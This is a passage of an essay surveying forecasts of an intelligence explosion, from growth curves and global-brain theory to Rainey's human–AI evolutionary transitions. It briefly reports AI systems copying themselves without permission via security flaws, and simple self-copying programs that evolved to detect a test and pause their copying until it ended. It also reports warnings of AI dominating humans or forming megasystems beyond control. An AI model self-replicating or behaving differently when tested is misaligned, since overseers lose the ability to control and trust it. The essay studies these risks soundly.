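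Modis also expects a slowdown, but he argues from the shape of the curve. He defines the change a milestone brings as inversely proportional to the time until the next one. On his list, the change per milestone has grown by a roughly constant factor, which means hyperbolic acceleration in calendar time. The growth rate of an S-curve follows a bell-shaped curve, and the early part of that curve looks the same. An S-curve can therefore look like a hyperbola heading for infinity until it is nearly halfway to its ceiling.

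Modis calculated that with constant acceleration, the next milestones would come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and by 2022 there would be one every six days. With an S-curve, he calculated that they would come in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515.

About twenty years after his first forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the early milestones had appeared. He thought the one due around 2033 might include achievements in AI. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone that had already happened, about as important as the internet, and moved the next one to 2050–2052. Modis (2026) still expects the pace of change to slow soon.

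New turning points have not arrived every few days, which refutes the forecast of infinite change in 2022. The S-curve is harder to test because Modis decided when AI had become a milestone. Someone who preferred constant acceleration could have counted the smartphone in 2007, the breakthrough in neural networks in 2012 and the transformer in 2017. These dates would have matched the faster forecast about as well as the arrival of AI in the early 2020s matched the slower S-curve forecast.

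S-curves also have an unknown ceiling, and Modis has often set it too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's Poulson processor had 3.1 billion transistors that year, and ten years later the best chips had about 37 times as many. He thought internet use outside the United States and the European Union would stay at about a third of the population for some time, but by 2025 more than two thirds of the world's people were online. An S-curve he fitted to the world population since 1900 levelled off in this century, but one he fitted to the population since the time of Christ rose to 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75%.

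### Roodman's simulated histories

Roodman produced the most careful forecast of this kind. He chose world output because he considers it a better guide than population to an economy's capacity to innovate. His main series runs from 10,000 BC, when he puts output at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. He based the first figure on an assumed four million people, each living on $400 a year. Such estimates are rough, and the historians whose population figures he cites admit, half-jokingly, that they occasionally pulled numbers "out of the sky."

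Unlike the earlier curves, Roodman's model includes chance. Growth tends to speed up as output rises, but random shocks also push output up and down, and each shock affects everything that comes later. A plague can delay a take-off by centuries, and a run of early inventions can bring it forward. When he simulated twenty histories from 10,000 BC, output became infinite before 3000 BC in one and had not done so by AD 5000 in several others.

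He then ran 10,000 simulations that included random variation. When they started in 10,000 BC, the median year in which output became infinite was 1527. When they started from actual output in 2019, it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. The probability that output would never become infinite was 1 in 10^69.

No forecast about the real economy deserves that much confidence. The range allows for random events and imprecise parameter estimates, but it assumes the equation is correct. Roodman tested the equation by fitting it only to data from before a given year and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. It was also above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, while the four values since 1990 were all low.

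If the equation were right, high and low results would appear in no particular order. Three high results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with earlier growth, which fits Hanson's separate growth modes better than it fits a single curve. The recent low results suggest another change, though Roodman thinks it could be a pause of a century or so rather than permanent.

His best argument for taking the model seriously comes from economic theory. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, equipment and skills doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. This triples each input from 2 to 6, and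 output rises ninefold to 36.

Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the economy becomes. Roodman finds that assumption implausible because richer societies spend more on research.

But the example also assumes that extra output leads to more workers, as Kremer's model did. Without that link, more output can still fund more research, but the feedback is much weaker. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion. However, the date of 2047 comes from a model in which the feedback never weakened, so it can't be used to predict when AI will restore that feedback.

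The curve that leads to 2047 implies growth of about 7% in 2020 and more than 8% in 2026. Actual growth was 2.7% in 2025, and NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* forecast that it would stay near that level through 2027. This gap delays the predicted date considerably because each doubling of the growth rate takes less time than the last, and the curve includes slow, early doublings that have not yet happened. In the original model, growth reaches 30% a year in 2043. If the model instead starts from 3.5%, the average for the two decades before 2020, growth doesn't reach 30% until about 2075.

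Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026) still gives 2047 as the median. He presents it as an outside view to challenge the common expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% or less. He does not expect output to become infinite, partly because real inventions take time to spread. He takes the infinities to mean that the world economy is less stable than the steady growth of the past two centuries suggests, and could shrink as well as explode. When he added natural resources to a simulated economy and let production use them up, output took off and then collapsed.

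## The global brain as the next evolutionary transition

Korotayev and Modis inferred a coming slowdown from lists of past events. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born physicist and computer scientist, had already proposed a general reason for such slowdowns in his 1977 book *The Phenomenon of Science*. He thought evolution advances when a new level of control forms over previously independent systems, and that each such step brings rapid growth that later slows. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen applied this theory to the internet. He expects superhuman intelligence to arise across a network of people and machines, without any single machine taking off.

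### From single cells to organisms

Turchin called the formation of a new level of control a metasystem transition. He and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn define it in *The Metasystem Transition*, part of Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopaedia that they edited with Heylighen. A metasystem forms when several copies of a system, possibly with variations, join into a larger system with a mechanism that controls their behaviour and production.

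The standard example is the step from single cells to multicellular organisms. A cell that can survive on its own divides, and the resulting cells stay together. At first, control only holds the cells together, and no separate part of the organism exercises it. Later the cells specialise and form tissues and organs, which hormones and nerves coordinate.

Turchin and Joslyn find the same pattern in computing. A mechanical calculator only does arithmetic. In a computer that stores its program in memory, the program controls the arithmetic. Fortran, an early programming language, added a third level, in which another program translated what the user wrote into instructions for the machine.

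The concept is so broad that examples are easy to find in hindsight. An army is a metasystem of conscripts, and the definition even covers a single system that acquires a controller without being copied. Predicting the next major transition requires knowing which of many possible controllers will matter, and the definition doesn't provide a way to identify them.

### Why the parts multiply

Once a new controller exists, the systems directly below it tend to multiply and diversify. Turchin called this the law of the branching growth of the penultimate level. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* explains it as a feedback loop. Many kinds of cell, for example, are of little use until something coordinates them, so control makes variety more useful, which in turn makes better control more useful. A small evolutionary change therefore speeds up greatly, then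 slows down as the system approaches a new equilibrium.

The beginning is slow because trial and error can search only small combinations. Genes are chains made from four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides. There are 1,024 possible chains of five nucleotides but about 10^30 chains of fifty, so blind search has almost no chance of finding one particular long chain. Once evolution had found a way to code for proteins with chains of nucleotides, the chains could grow to many thousands of units.

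This process follows an S-curve. People living through its steep middle part would see an explosion and might expect it to continue, but in Turchin's theory it is one phase of a transition that ends in a new equilibrium. Good's intelligence explosion comes from the most capable machine repeatedly designing a better one, whereas in Turchin's theory the parts multiply while something else comes to control them. An observer applying Turchin's theory would therefore treat a rapid increase in the number of AI systems as a sign that a new level of control was forming above them.

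Some recent writers describe AI in similar terms. In an essay that Bownds (2026) reposted on his blog, Benjamin Bratton, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika expect the next intelligence explosion to be social, as earlier major transitions in life were. Another passage on the blog describes a "population explosion of AI agents" while birth rates are falling in the world's major centres.

AI agents are multiplying, but that alone is weak evidence for Turchin's law. Companies would also run more agents if the agents had simply become cheaper and more useful. The law requires a controller that makes the larger number worthwhile. It doesn't specify how fast the number grows or at what size growth stops. A process can be explosive in Turchin's sense and still be too slow for anyone to notice. Cells, for example, took hundreds of millions of years to go from small clusters to large animals.

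### Heylighen's network

Heylighen and Joslyn (1999) applied the law to the present, suggesting that thinking is the level now growing explosively and that a "global brain" with superhuman intelligence may form above it. Heylighen defines the global brain as the intelligence that emerges from all people and technologies as they interact through the internet. People and computers correspond to neurons, and the links between them correspond to synapses.

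In *The Global Brain*, Heylighen describes how such a network could learn. Problems and opportunities travel along links between people and devices. A link gets stronger when someone benefits from what arrives along it, so useful links carry more traffic and useless ones weaken. The connections between neurons change in a similar way when a brain learns.

Nobody has to direct this process. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen gives Wikipedia as an example. A few dozen people who have never met may edit the same article. Each reacts to the text the others have left, good passages tend to survive, and the article improves without a plan. Heylighen calls this stigmergy, a term from the study of insects such as wasps, which add cells to a nest in response to what other wasps have built.

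Wikipedia shows that a network can produce something no member could have produced alone. It is less clear evidence of a new level of control. Turchin and Joslyn allow control to begin as just a force that holds the parts together, so by their standard the internet may have been a metasystem for decades. It may not be one yet under a stricter standard that requires something like a nervous system.

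People are also much harder to unite than cells. An animal's cells are nearly identical genetically, whereas people who cooperate still compete for money, status and power. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995), which Heylighen wrote with the psychologist Donald Campbell, concluded that this competition keeps human societies only weakly integrated, and that global integration would be slow and difficult.

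By 2007 Heylighen expected it to be much shorter. He used two equations from Korotayev and colleagues for the world's population, *N*, and its level of technology, *T*:

d*N*/d*t* = *a*(*bT* − *N*)*N*

d*T*/d*t* = *cNT*

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The feedback is the same as in Kremer's model, and *bT* is the ceiling that technology sets for the population. If the population stays close to this ceiling, *N* is roughly proportional to *T*, so technology grows at a rate proportional to its own square and follows a hyperbola. The model accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962, but it fails after 1962.

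Heylighen suggested that the feedback had continued but had shifted from the number of people to their health, education and ability to innovate, which he called human potential. This is plausible, since better-educated people probably invent more. But he admitted that human potential is difficult to quantify, so the suggestion also lets his forecast stand despite the clearest evidence against it.

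Heylighen put the resulting singularity, in the mathematical sense, at around 2040. Besides the dates of Vinge, von Foerster and Kurzweil, he listed an extrapolation by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, which gave 2052, give or take ten years. He used Turchin's theory to interpret the singularity as the transition to the global brain, but not to calculate the year.

### The case against a brain in a vat

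*Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (Heylighen, 2012) uses this picture to dispute Chalmers's argument that human-level AI would lead to systems far beyond any human. It argues that intelligence cannot arise in a closed system, because it depends on a dense, constant exchange with the world through senses and movement. A child who misjudges the weight of a cup finds out by picking it up, whereas a program that only processes symbols gets no such correction. If Heylighen is right, superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a network that already includes people, who can sense and act in the world.

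The same objection also concerns values, which a mind needs to tell which problems matter and which results are good. Living things have values because natural selection eliminated organisms that pursued the wrong things over a very long time, and a program has no such history. Heylighen thinks that without values a self-improving system would lack a direction in which to improve, so its supposed explosion would slow down and level off.

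Chalmers replied that his argument applies equally well to an AI system with a robotic body and other intelligent systems around it. If a body and a culture are necessary, engineers can provide them. He argued that values would be no obstacle either, because Heylighen's only reason for thinking AI would lack them was that they require a rich environment. Chalmers counted Heylighen among the sceptics who had not really engaged with his premises.

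The reply is reasonable up to a point, but it implies somewhat slower progress, because a robot has to wait for a cup to fall however fast it thinks. This hardly affects Chalmers's slow timetable, but a take-off within days would need a simulation accurate enough to replace the real world.

More recent critics have made the same point about values. Johannes Jaeger (2023) argues that living things can set their own goals because they build and maintain themselves, whereas a programmer gives an algorithm its target. Ali Hossaini, an engineer at King's College London, writes that present AI systems pursue only the goals others give them. Heylighen was still writing about AI's lack of goal-directedness in March 2026, in his newsletter *The Self-Organizing Universe*.

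An intelligence explosion could happen even if they are all right about where goals come from. A system could be assigned the goal of making the next model better at AI research. If it pursued that goal well enough, it would keep the loop of self-improvement going without having any goals of its own.

### What the square roots prove

Heylighen also argues mathematically that a program that keeps applying itself to its own results, with no new input, will settle down instead of exploding. Repeatedly taking square roots has this effect. Starting from 100, the results are 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.15 and so on, towards 1. Mathematicians call 1 a fixed point of this operation because the square root of 1 is 1.

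The example shows that repetition alone does not produce unlimited growth. But the result depends on the key pressed. Pressing the squaring key repeatedly turns 100 into 10,000, then 100 million, and the numbers keep growing without limit.

Repeated square roots converge because taking the root brings numbers closer together. The numbers 100 and 10,000 are 9,900 apart, while their square roots, 10 and 100, are only 90 apart. If a function always shrinks the distance between two numbers by at least some fixed factor, applying it repeatedly leads to the same fixed point from any starting number. To apply this to AI, Heylighen has to assume that a large difference between two designers leads to a smaller difference between the systems they design. This contradicts Chalmers's proportionality thesis, so the calculator example illustrates the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

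Chalmers himself passes on a more realistic example, which he heard from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley. A "superteacher" would be better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including the training of teachers. By Good's reasoning, the superteacher would train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, but few people would expect one. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the human brain ultimately limits them all.

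The height of the fixed point matters too. Suppose each step takes the square root and multiplies it by 1,000. Starting from 100, the series goes to 10,000, 100,000, 316,228 and 562,341. It also converges, but to a million, ten thousand times its starting value. In Heylighen's own series the numbers fall, but a sensible developer would avoid this by going back to the previous version.

A real closed system has already settled far above the human level in one narrow field. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave its program AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go but no human games to learn from. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the earlier program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

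Heylighen could fairly answer that Go is a special case, because its rules settle who has won and so supply the values that he thinks a program lacks. But computers can also score some work outside games. They can check whether a program passes its tests and how fast it runs, which is how Anthropic measures Claude's improvements to training code. Nobody has an equally easy and reliable test of whether a research question is worth asking. Heylighen's objection is therefore weak for the parts of AI research that machines can score and much stronger for the rest.

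### Language models as a test

Heylighen's argument implies that a system without a body or rich senses should not get close to human intelligence. Language models, which learned mostly from text, have got much closer than this suggests. In METR's tests, the best of them often complete software tasks that take people many hours.

They also work with very little information from outside. In the research tests behind Chan and colleagues' estimate, 500,000 tokens over eight hours came to about 17 a second. If each token is a choice among about 100,000 possibilities, it carries at most 17 bits, so the flow is at most about 300 bits a second. A common estimate for one human eye is ten million bits a second. A long programming task evidently does not require high bandwidth, though catching a ball may.

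Heylighen's defenders can reply that language models were never brains in a vat, because the text they learn from was written by people with bodies and records what those people learned from dealing with the world. *LLMs as Humanity's DNA* (Pourdavood, 2025) compares the models to DNA because they store compressed patterns of human expression that become meaningful only when people interpret them. This comparison fits a chatbot better than an agent. If Claude rewrites a training program and it runs faster, the speedup doesn't depend on anyone reading the code.

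The reply defends only a weaker version of the argument. If a machine can gain the benefits of a body by reading, some bodies must have existed, but the machine does not need one of its own. A single company can then copy the text, train a model on it and pull ahead of everyone else, which is the local take-off that Heylighen wanted to rule out.

His claim about values has held up better. People still direct the agents at OpenAI and often have to step in. But the share of research work that Anthropic's systems finish with only broad supervision rose steeply during 2026. Many more months of such growth would be hard to reconcile with a permanent lack of values.

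The systems of 2026 also fit Heylighen's picture in ways that fewer people expected in 2012. They learned from the writing of very many people, and they work inside a network of users, websites and other programs. The philosopher Susan Schneider builds on this in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024). She calls language models "savant systems" because they are far better than people at some things and much worse at others. She argues that people who exchange information with them, even through an ordinary phone, become working parts of a global brain.

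Her version is less optimistic than Heylighen's. There could be several global brains, and one of them might belong to a company such as Google's owner, Alphabet. AI services from different companies could also combine into "megasystems" that nobody designed, and methods for controlling a single model would not cover them.

Neither version covers in much depth how unequal the parts are. A neuron can do almost nothing alone, while one AI agent can finish a day's programming without help from the rest of the internet. A few companies decide how the leading models behave, and every copy of a model changes when its owner updates it. This makes control more centralised than it is in Wikipedia or a brain.

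### When it would happen and how anyone would know

Turchin's law predicts that growth will be slow, then fast, then slow again, but not how long each phase will last. In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) instead extrapolated existing trends and expected the global brain to acquire almost divine abilities "within the next few decades". Schneider thought in January 2025 that a global brain either already existed or would probably exist within five to ten years.

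These forecasts are hard to check because the arrival of a global brain is not a definite event. By Heylighen's definition, some form of it has existed since people first solved problems together online. Schneider admits that a global brain could have hidden capacities, which makes it hard to tell whether one already exists. Heylighen's list of abilities is more useful here because it includes providing any product or service at negligible cost. If most things still cost a good deal in 2050, that forecast will have failed.

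Heylighen qualified his forecast by warning of cascading failures, false beliefs that spread like parasites and a political backlash against rapid change, and wrote that nobody could predict their exact effects. With Shima Beigi and Clément Vidal, he has also presented the wider theory as a source of meaning and values. Their *The Third Story of the Universe* (2024) invites people to work towards a more integrated planet. That invitation can remain attractive however long the transition takes, so it is a poor guide to timing.

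Heylighen claims that superhuman intelligence can emerge only from a network of people and machines, so people must contribute something that machines cannot replace. OpenAI already records how often its agents need human help. If the agents stopped needing help and research continued to speed up, Heylighen's claim would fail, because people would no longer be a necessary part of the system that was getting more intelligent. Turchin's theory could still hold, because a new level of control might form over AI agents alone.

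## Humans and AI as a new evolutionary individual

Under Heylighen's definition, people and machines form a global brain wherever they solve problems together. Evolutionary biologists are stricter, and count a group as a new individual only if natural selection can act on it as a unit, as it does on a single animal. Paul Rainey, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, has argued since 2023 that people and AI could come to meet this condition together.

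### What makes a group an individual

Natural selection acts on things that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. A honeybee colony does this as a unit. Colonies differ from one another, a successful colony founds new ones, and the new colonies resemble it because they descend from the same queen. Biologists call the origin of a higher-level unit like this an evolutionary transition in individuality.

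This concept is narrower than the one Maynard Smith and Szathmáry introduced in 1995. Their eight major transitions also included changes in how living things store and pass on information, such as the origin of language. Critics complained that the list lacked theoretical unity, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), and biologists have since concentrated on transitions that produce new individuals.

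In a fraternal transition, relatives stay together, as when dividing cells stopped separating and formed a body. The cells are nearly identical, so a new body will resemble the old one. The difficulty is getting the group to reproduce as a unit. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners join, as when two microbes merged to form the complex cell. Each partner could already reproduce, but they had to start reproducing together, in the same combination every time.

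Selection acts on groups only once they reproduce, so it cannot explain how they first came to do so. Rainey proposes that the environment can at first cause groups to reproduce, which he calls ecological scaffolding. For example, bacteria in a pond might need oxygen from the surface and be able to stay there only by clinging to reeds. Each reed carries its own mat of cells. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat drift over and settle on the empty reed. The mats vary, die and leave offspring that resemble them, though the cells have no inborn ability to form a body.

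*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Rainey's colleagues put equal numbers of both into 60 small wells, so that each well looked yellow. Every two days they chose 30 wells, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, the green strain took over because it grew slightly faster. When they chose the yellowest wells, both strains were still present after 35 rounds.

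Selection on the pair as a unit can therefore keep two partners together even when one would otherwise outcompete the other. But the researchers did the selecting, and the experiment does not show that the bacteria evolved any bond themselves. Such bonds have evolved in computer models, where they then kept the partners together without outside help.

### From family phones to a general theory

Rainey considers a fraternal transition among humans almost impossible. Human societies do not produce daughter societies as beehives do. A dictator could force people into closed groups that split whenever they reached a certain size, but individuals would gain by breaking the rules, and the arrangement would collapse once enforcement stopped.

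He thinks a partnership with AI would be much easier. A law could require everyone to have a personal AI device and require parents to copy the contents of theirs to their children's. Children would then inherit both their parents' genes and an AI that had adapted to their parents. If some combinations of person and AI led to more children than others, selection would act on the combination. Parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions, though usually not for this purpose.

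One objection is that people have always handed down tools. Rainey accepts that the same reasoning could apply to hammers, but points out that AI learns and responds to its user in real time, so the two could become dependent on each other much faster. This is a difference in speed, since a hammer that stays in a family of carpenters for generations is inherited in the same sense as the AI.

In 2023 Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable". He and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg argued more tentatively in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that this could happen as people and AI grow more interdependent. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see: AI influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people and AI shape each other's behaviour, and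 people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. These signs show dependence, but not that people and AI are becoming one evolutionary individual, since people also depend on electricity without inheriting it from their parents.

Rainey's next paper was more cautious still. According to the institute's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the paper sets out the conditions for recognising a transition but does not predict one.

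### Three routes and a contagious cancer

In most known transitions, the partners existed separately before they joined. AI is different because humans made it. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks how a lineage and something it produces could become parts of a new individual.

Transmissible cancer shows that something an organism produces can become an evolving population in its own right. A contagious tumour in dogs descends from the cells of a single dog that lived thousands of years ago. The tumour cells pass from dog to dog, mutate and undergo natural selection. Tasmanian devils and some shellfish have contagious cancers too. These cancers exploit their hosts and do not reproduce together with them. A dog with the tumour does not have puppies that inherit a matching tumour, so the dog and tumour are not a new individual.

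An offshoot that harms the group it came from can sometimes become part of that group. In experiments with bacteria, mutant cells that exploited a simple group later started new groups, much as egg cells start new bodies.

Rainey describes three routes by which humans and AI might form an individual. The table also includes the case in which replicating AI never allies with people.

| Kind of AI | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the human–AI whole reproduce? | Biological comparison |
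|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI that its owner updates | No | No | The reeds in the pond |
| Replicating AI that stays independent | Yes | No | Transmissible cancer |
| Replicating AI allied with people | Yes | Only if the partners come to reproduce together | The microbes that formed the complex cell |
| AI that children inherit | Through copying from parents | Yes, if the copying is reliable | Mitochondria, which pass from mother to child |

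Today's language models are persistent AI. Their owners retrain them and keep the improvements, but the models have no offspring. They can still influence human evolution by changing which people do well. Even if an institution allowed people to have children only while using a particular AI, the combination of person and AI would not reproduce, so this route does not meet the criteria for a new evolutionary individual.

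Replicating AI would meet the criteria on its own, as a tumour does. To form an individual with people, it would also need interests that matched theirs and ways to punish or avoid partners that cheated. Inherited AI is Rainey's clearest candidate, because a rule of inheritance would create the parents and offspring that selection requires. Inherited AI would meet the criteria only if people adopted and kept such a rule, which no country has done.

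Rainey also suggests that companies could become the new individuals. They vary and compete, but they do not usually reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were all stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system, recruit new people to work with it and start a second company much like the first. Competition would then favour the systems that produced the most successful copies, and employees would keep their jobs if they followed the system's routines.

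### Digital information as inheritance

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) argue in *Information in the Biosphere* that a major transition has already begun, in which living things and human societies are fusing with digital technology. They use the broader concept of a transition, which can include a new way to store and copy information. DNA took over from RNA, language added a second kind of inheritance, and digital code is now adding another.

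Their case rests partly on the amount of digital data. The world stored about 5 zettabytes in 2014 (a zettabyte is a billion trillion bytes), and the amount had been doubling about every two and a half years. The genomes of all 7.2 billion people then alive would have taken up a five-hundredth of that space. The DNA in all the cells on Earth is equivalent to about 13 trillion trillion trillion bytes, and they calculate that digital storage could match this in about 110 years.

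That date is based on growth of 38% a year, the top of their range. With a doubling every two and a half years, it would take about 128 years. The totals also include copies, such as the trillions of nearly identical genomes in a human body or the many computer files of a popular film. The comparison is much less dramatic when it measures information transmission. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* estimates that living things transmit about a billion times as much information per second as technology does.

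The quality of the copying matters more. DNA copying makes roughly one error in every hundred million to ten billion units, while digital copying can be millions of times more accurate. New digital variants therefore come mostly from deliberate changes, such as edits to a Wikipedia page, and people can pass on those improvements directly. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after an early theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Improvement this way can be far faster than waiting for useful mutations.

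Digital code is clearly a system of inheritance, but that does not mean humans and AI are becoming one individual. A file that anyone can download has no particular family or company as its parent. Gillings and colleagues' figures show how fast people are accumulating data, but the date when digital storage exceeds the information held in DNA would not mark a change in what reproduces.

### A forecast measured in generations

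Rainey gives no date. The rule he imagines could take effect as soon as a government passed it, but selection on families would need many human generations. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, whereas 35 human generations, at 25 years each, would take 875 years.

If one kind of inherited AI passed only from parents to children and gave families 10% more children than other kinds, it would take about 96 generations, or 2,400 years, to spread from 1% of families to 99%. Even if it gave them twice as many children, it would take about 330 years.

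A useful AI would spread much faster because people would buy it, but this would make inheritance within families less reliable, which weakens the case for a new individual. Rainey says that people and the microbes in their bodies would evolve as units only if babies got their microbes strictly from their mothers and picked up no others later. The same condition applies to AI. A child who replaces the family's system with a better product, or whose system gets the same update as everyone else's, no longer inherits much from their parents.

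Companies could avoid this delay, since one company might found another within months. The version of Rainey's proposal based on companies is the only one with a timescale close to those in most take-off forecasts.

The theory is more definite about what happens to the parts that combine in a transition. Rainey writes that in every known case they progressively lost their autonomy. This pattern follows partly from the 1995 definition, which requires parts that can no longer reproduce alone. Rainey also warns that the partner that starts a transition may not end up in control. When two microbes formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they invented AI.

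Hochberg is less worried. He describes such a change as "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But that is little reassurance to the humans who would lose autonomy.

### AI that evolves without people

Szathmáry, who helped create the theory of major transitions, now worries about a transition in which AI needs no human partner. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes two ways in which AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems to copy, as farmers choose which cattle to breed. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those best at spreading become common. Szathmáry warned that AI could then "replace or at least dominate humans", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary.

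The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this is further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he calls present AI evolution domesticated, because people set the tests and control the copying. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting security flaws, though they admit that this was not a result of evolution. To evolve, a copying program also has to produce variants that pass on their differences, and find computers to run on for many generations.

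Boudry is right about most AI today, but control over breeding can fail. In the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simple self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He moved each mutant to a test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The programs soon evolved to detect the test and pause their copying until it was over.

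Neither scenario is quite the take-off that Good described, in which machines design their successors and selection may play no part. Such a take-off could happen within a single human generation, before any family had passed on an AI. A transition could still follow if AI continued to need people, for example to run power stations and factories. Otherwise, selection would have no partnership to act on. Rainey compares one human society replacing another to grey squirrels displacing red ones in Britain, which did not create a new evolutionary individual. AI replacing people would be similar, though Szathmáry would still call it a major transition.

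A take-off and a transition could also happen together. If the companies that automated AI research began to copy themselves in the way Rainey describes, their AI systems could improve rapidly while their employees became parts of a larger evolutionary individual.

### How far the concept stretches

Some biologists object to applying the theory to human societies. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) builds on an argument by the biologist Daniel McShea. McShea uses Leigh Van Valen's distinction between three ways to succeed under selection: persisting, growing and reproducing. Only reproduction lets selection act on many variants at once and build up complex adaptations, and societies mostly persist and grow. McShea adds that people belong to many overlapping groups, can usually change roles, and have not become simpler as their societies became more complex.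 He admits that these judgements are impressionistic, because nobody has the data to compare societies with organisms.

Rainey agrees about societies, and inherited AI avoids the main objection because it includes reproduction by design. The objection applies more strongly to his example of companies. A restaurant chain already copies its manual to new branches and hires new staff to follow it, but the branches belong to one firm, so the chain is growing rather than reproducing. AI could make such copying much more exact without turning it into reproduction. McShea's other points apply too, since one person may use different AI systems at home and at work and can switch between them.

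The proposed unit of evolution also keeps changing. In 2023 it was a person with a device. Bownds (2025) took Rainey and Hochberg to mean competition between whole cultures that had absorbed AI, and in 2026 the unit could be a company. These units would reproduce at very different speeds, if they reproduced at all.

Nejad Kourki worries more generally that a loose version of the theory makes its predictions too easy to accept. The ecologist Yohay Carmel, for example, predicts that societies will control their members more as a transition advances. But some early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine were complex without strong central control. Anyone who expects AI to take control from people because transitions always work that way first has to show that a transition is happening.

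### What would show a transition under way

Rainey thinks people could easily miss such a transition. AI began as a tool and still looks subordinate, so people may go on calling it a tool after it has become part of how they reproduce. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* raises a related problem. If a higher level of organization is only beginning to form, its future parts have little to compare it with.

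Close integration alone would be a poor sign that a person and an AI had become a new evolutionary individual. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that the two could think together very closely without producing offspring, and that many things evolve as units without thinking. Shi describes five levels of integration, from occasional use of the AI to a shared memory that both partners maintain and revise, and finds no evidence yet for the highest level.

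For families, researchers could check whether children's AI systems resemble their parents' systems more than those of other people who use the same product, and whether the resemblance lasts into adulthood. They would then have to show that differences between the systems affect how many children people have, independently of income and education. A late sign of the transition would be that neither humans nor AI systems could reproduce without the other.

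The equivalent for companies would be a record of which firms started as copies of which others. If new firms kept their parent firm's habits after separating from it, and some lines of firms left many more descendants than others, selection could be acting on people and AI together. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to agree on measurable thresholds for when an AI deployment has become able to evolve. Those thresholds are for AI systems, and a company could meet them long before its employees had become parts of a new evolutionary individual.

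## Arguments that new knowledge and new forms of life cannot be predicted

Rainey gives no date for a union of humans and AI, and on one view no theory of history or evolution could, because the future depends on things that nobody can describe yet. The philosopher Karl Popper made this argument about scientific knowledge, and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman made it about the functions that evolution produces. An intelligence explosion would consist largely of new discoveries, so their arguments seem to cast doubt on any forecast of one.

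### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper used the word "historicism" for the view that social science should aim to predict history by finding the laws or trends behind it. One of his main examples was Marx's claim that capitalism must give way to socialism. He criticised this view in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which also appeared in Spanish as *La miseria del historicismo* (Popper, 1972). In a preface dated 1957 he admitted that the book showed only that historicism was a poor method. He then outlined what he considered a refutation:

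1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism has set itself an impossible aim.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) uses the economist Thomas Malthus as an illustration. Malthus expected population growth to end in mass starvation. He reasoned from the farming methods of his day and could not account for the better ones that people discovered later.

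The argument depends mostly on the claim that scientific knowledge is unpredictable. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest gives the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, that knowledge would have been part of what was known in 1957, not a future discovery.

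Popper did not regard this as a proof. His proof relied on the claim that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He had first defended this more technical claim in a 1950 paper.

### Why a predictor cannot foresee its own results

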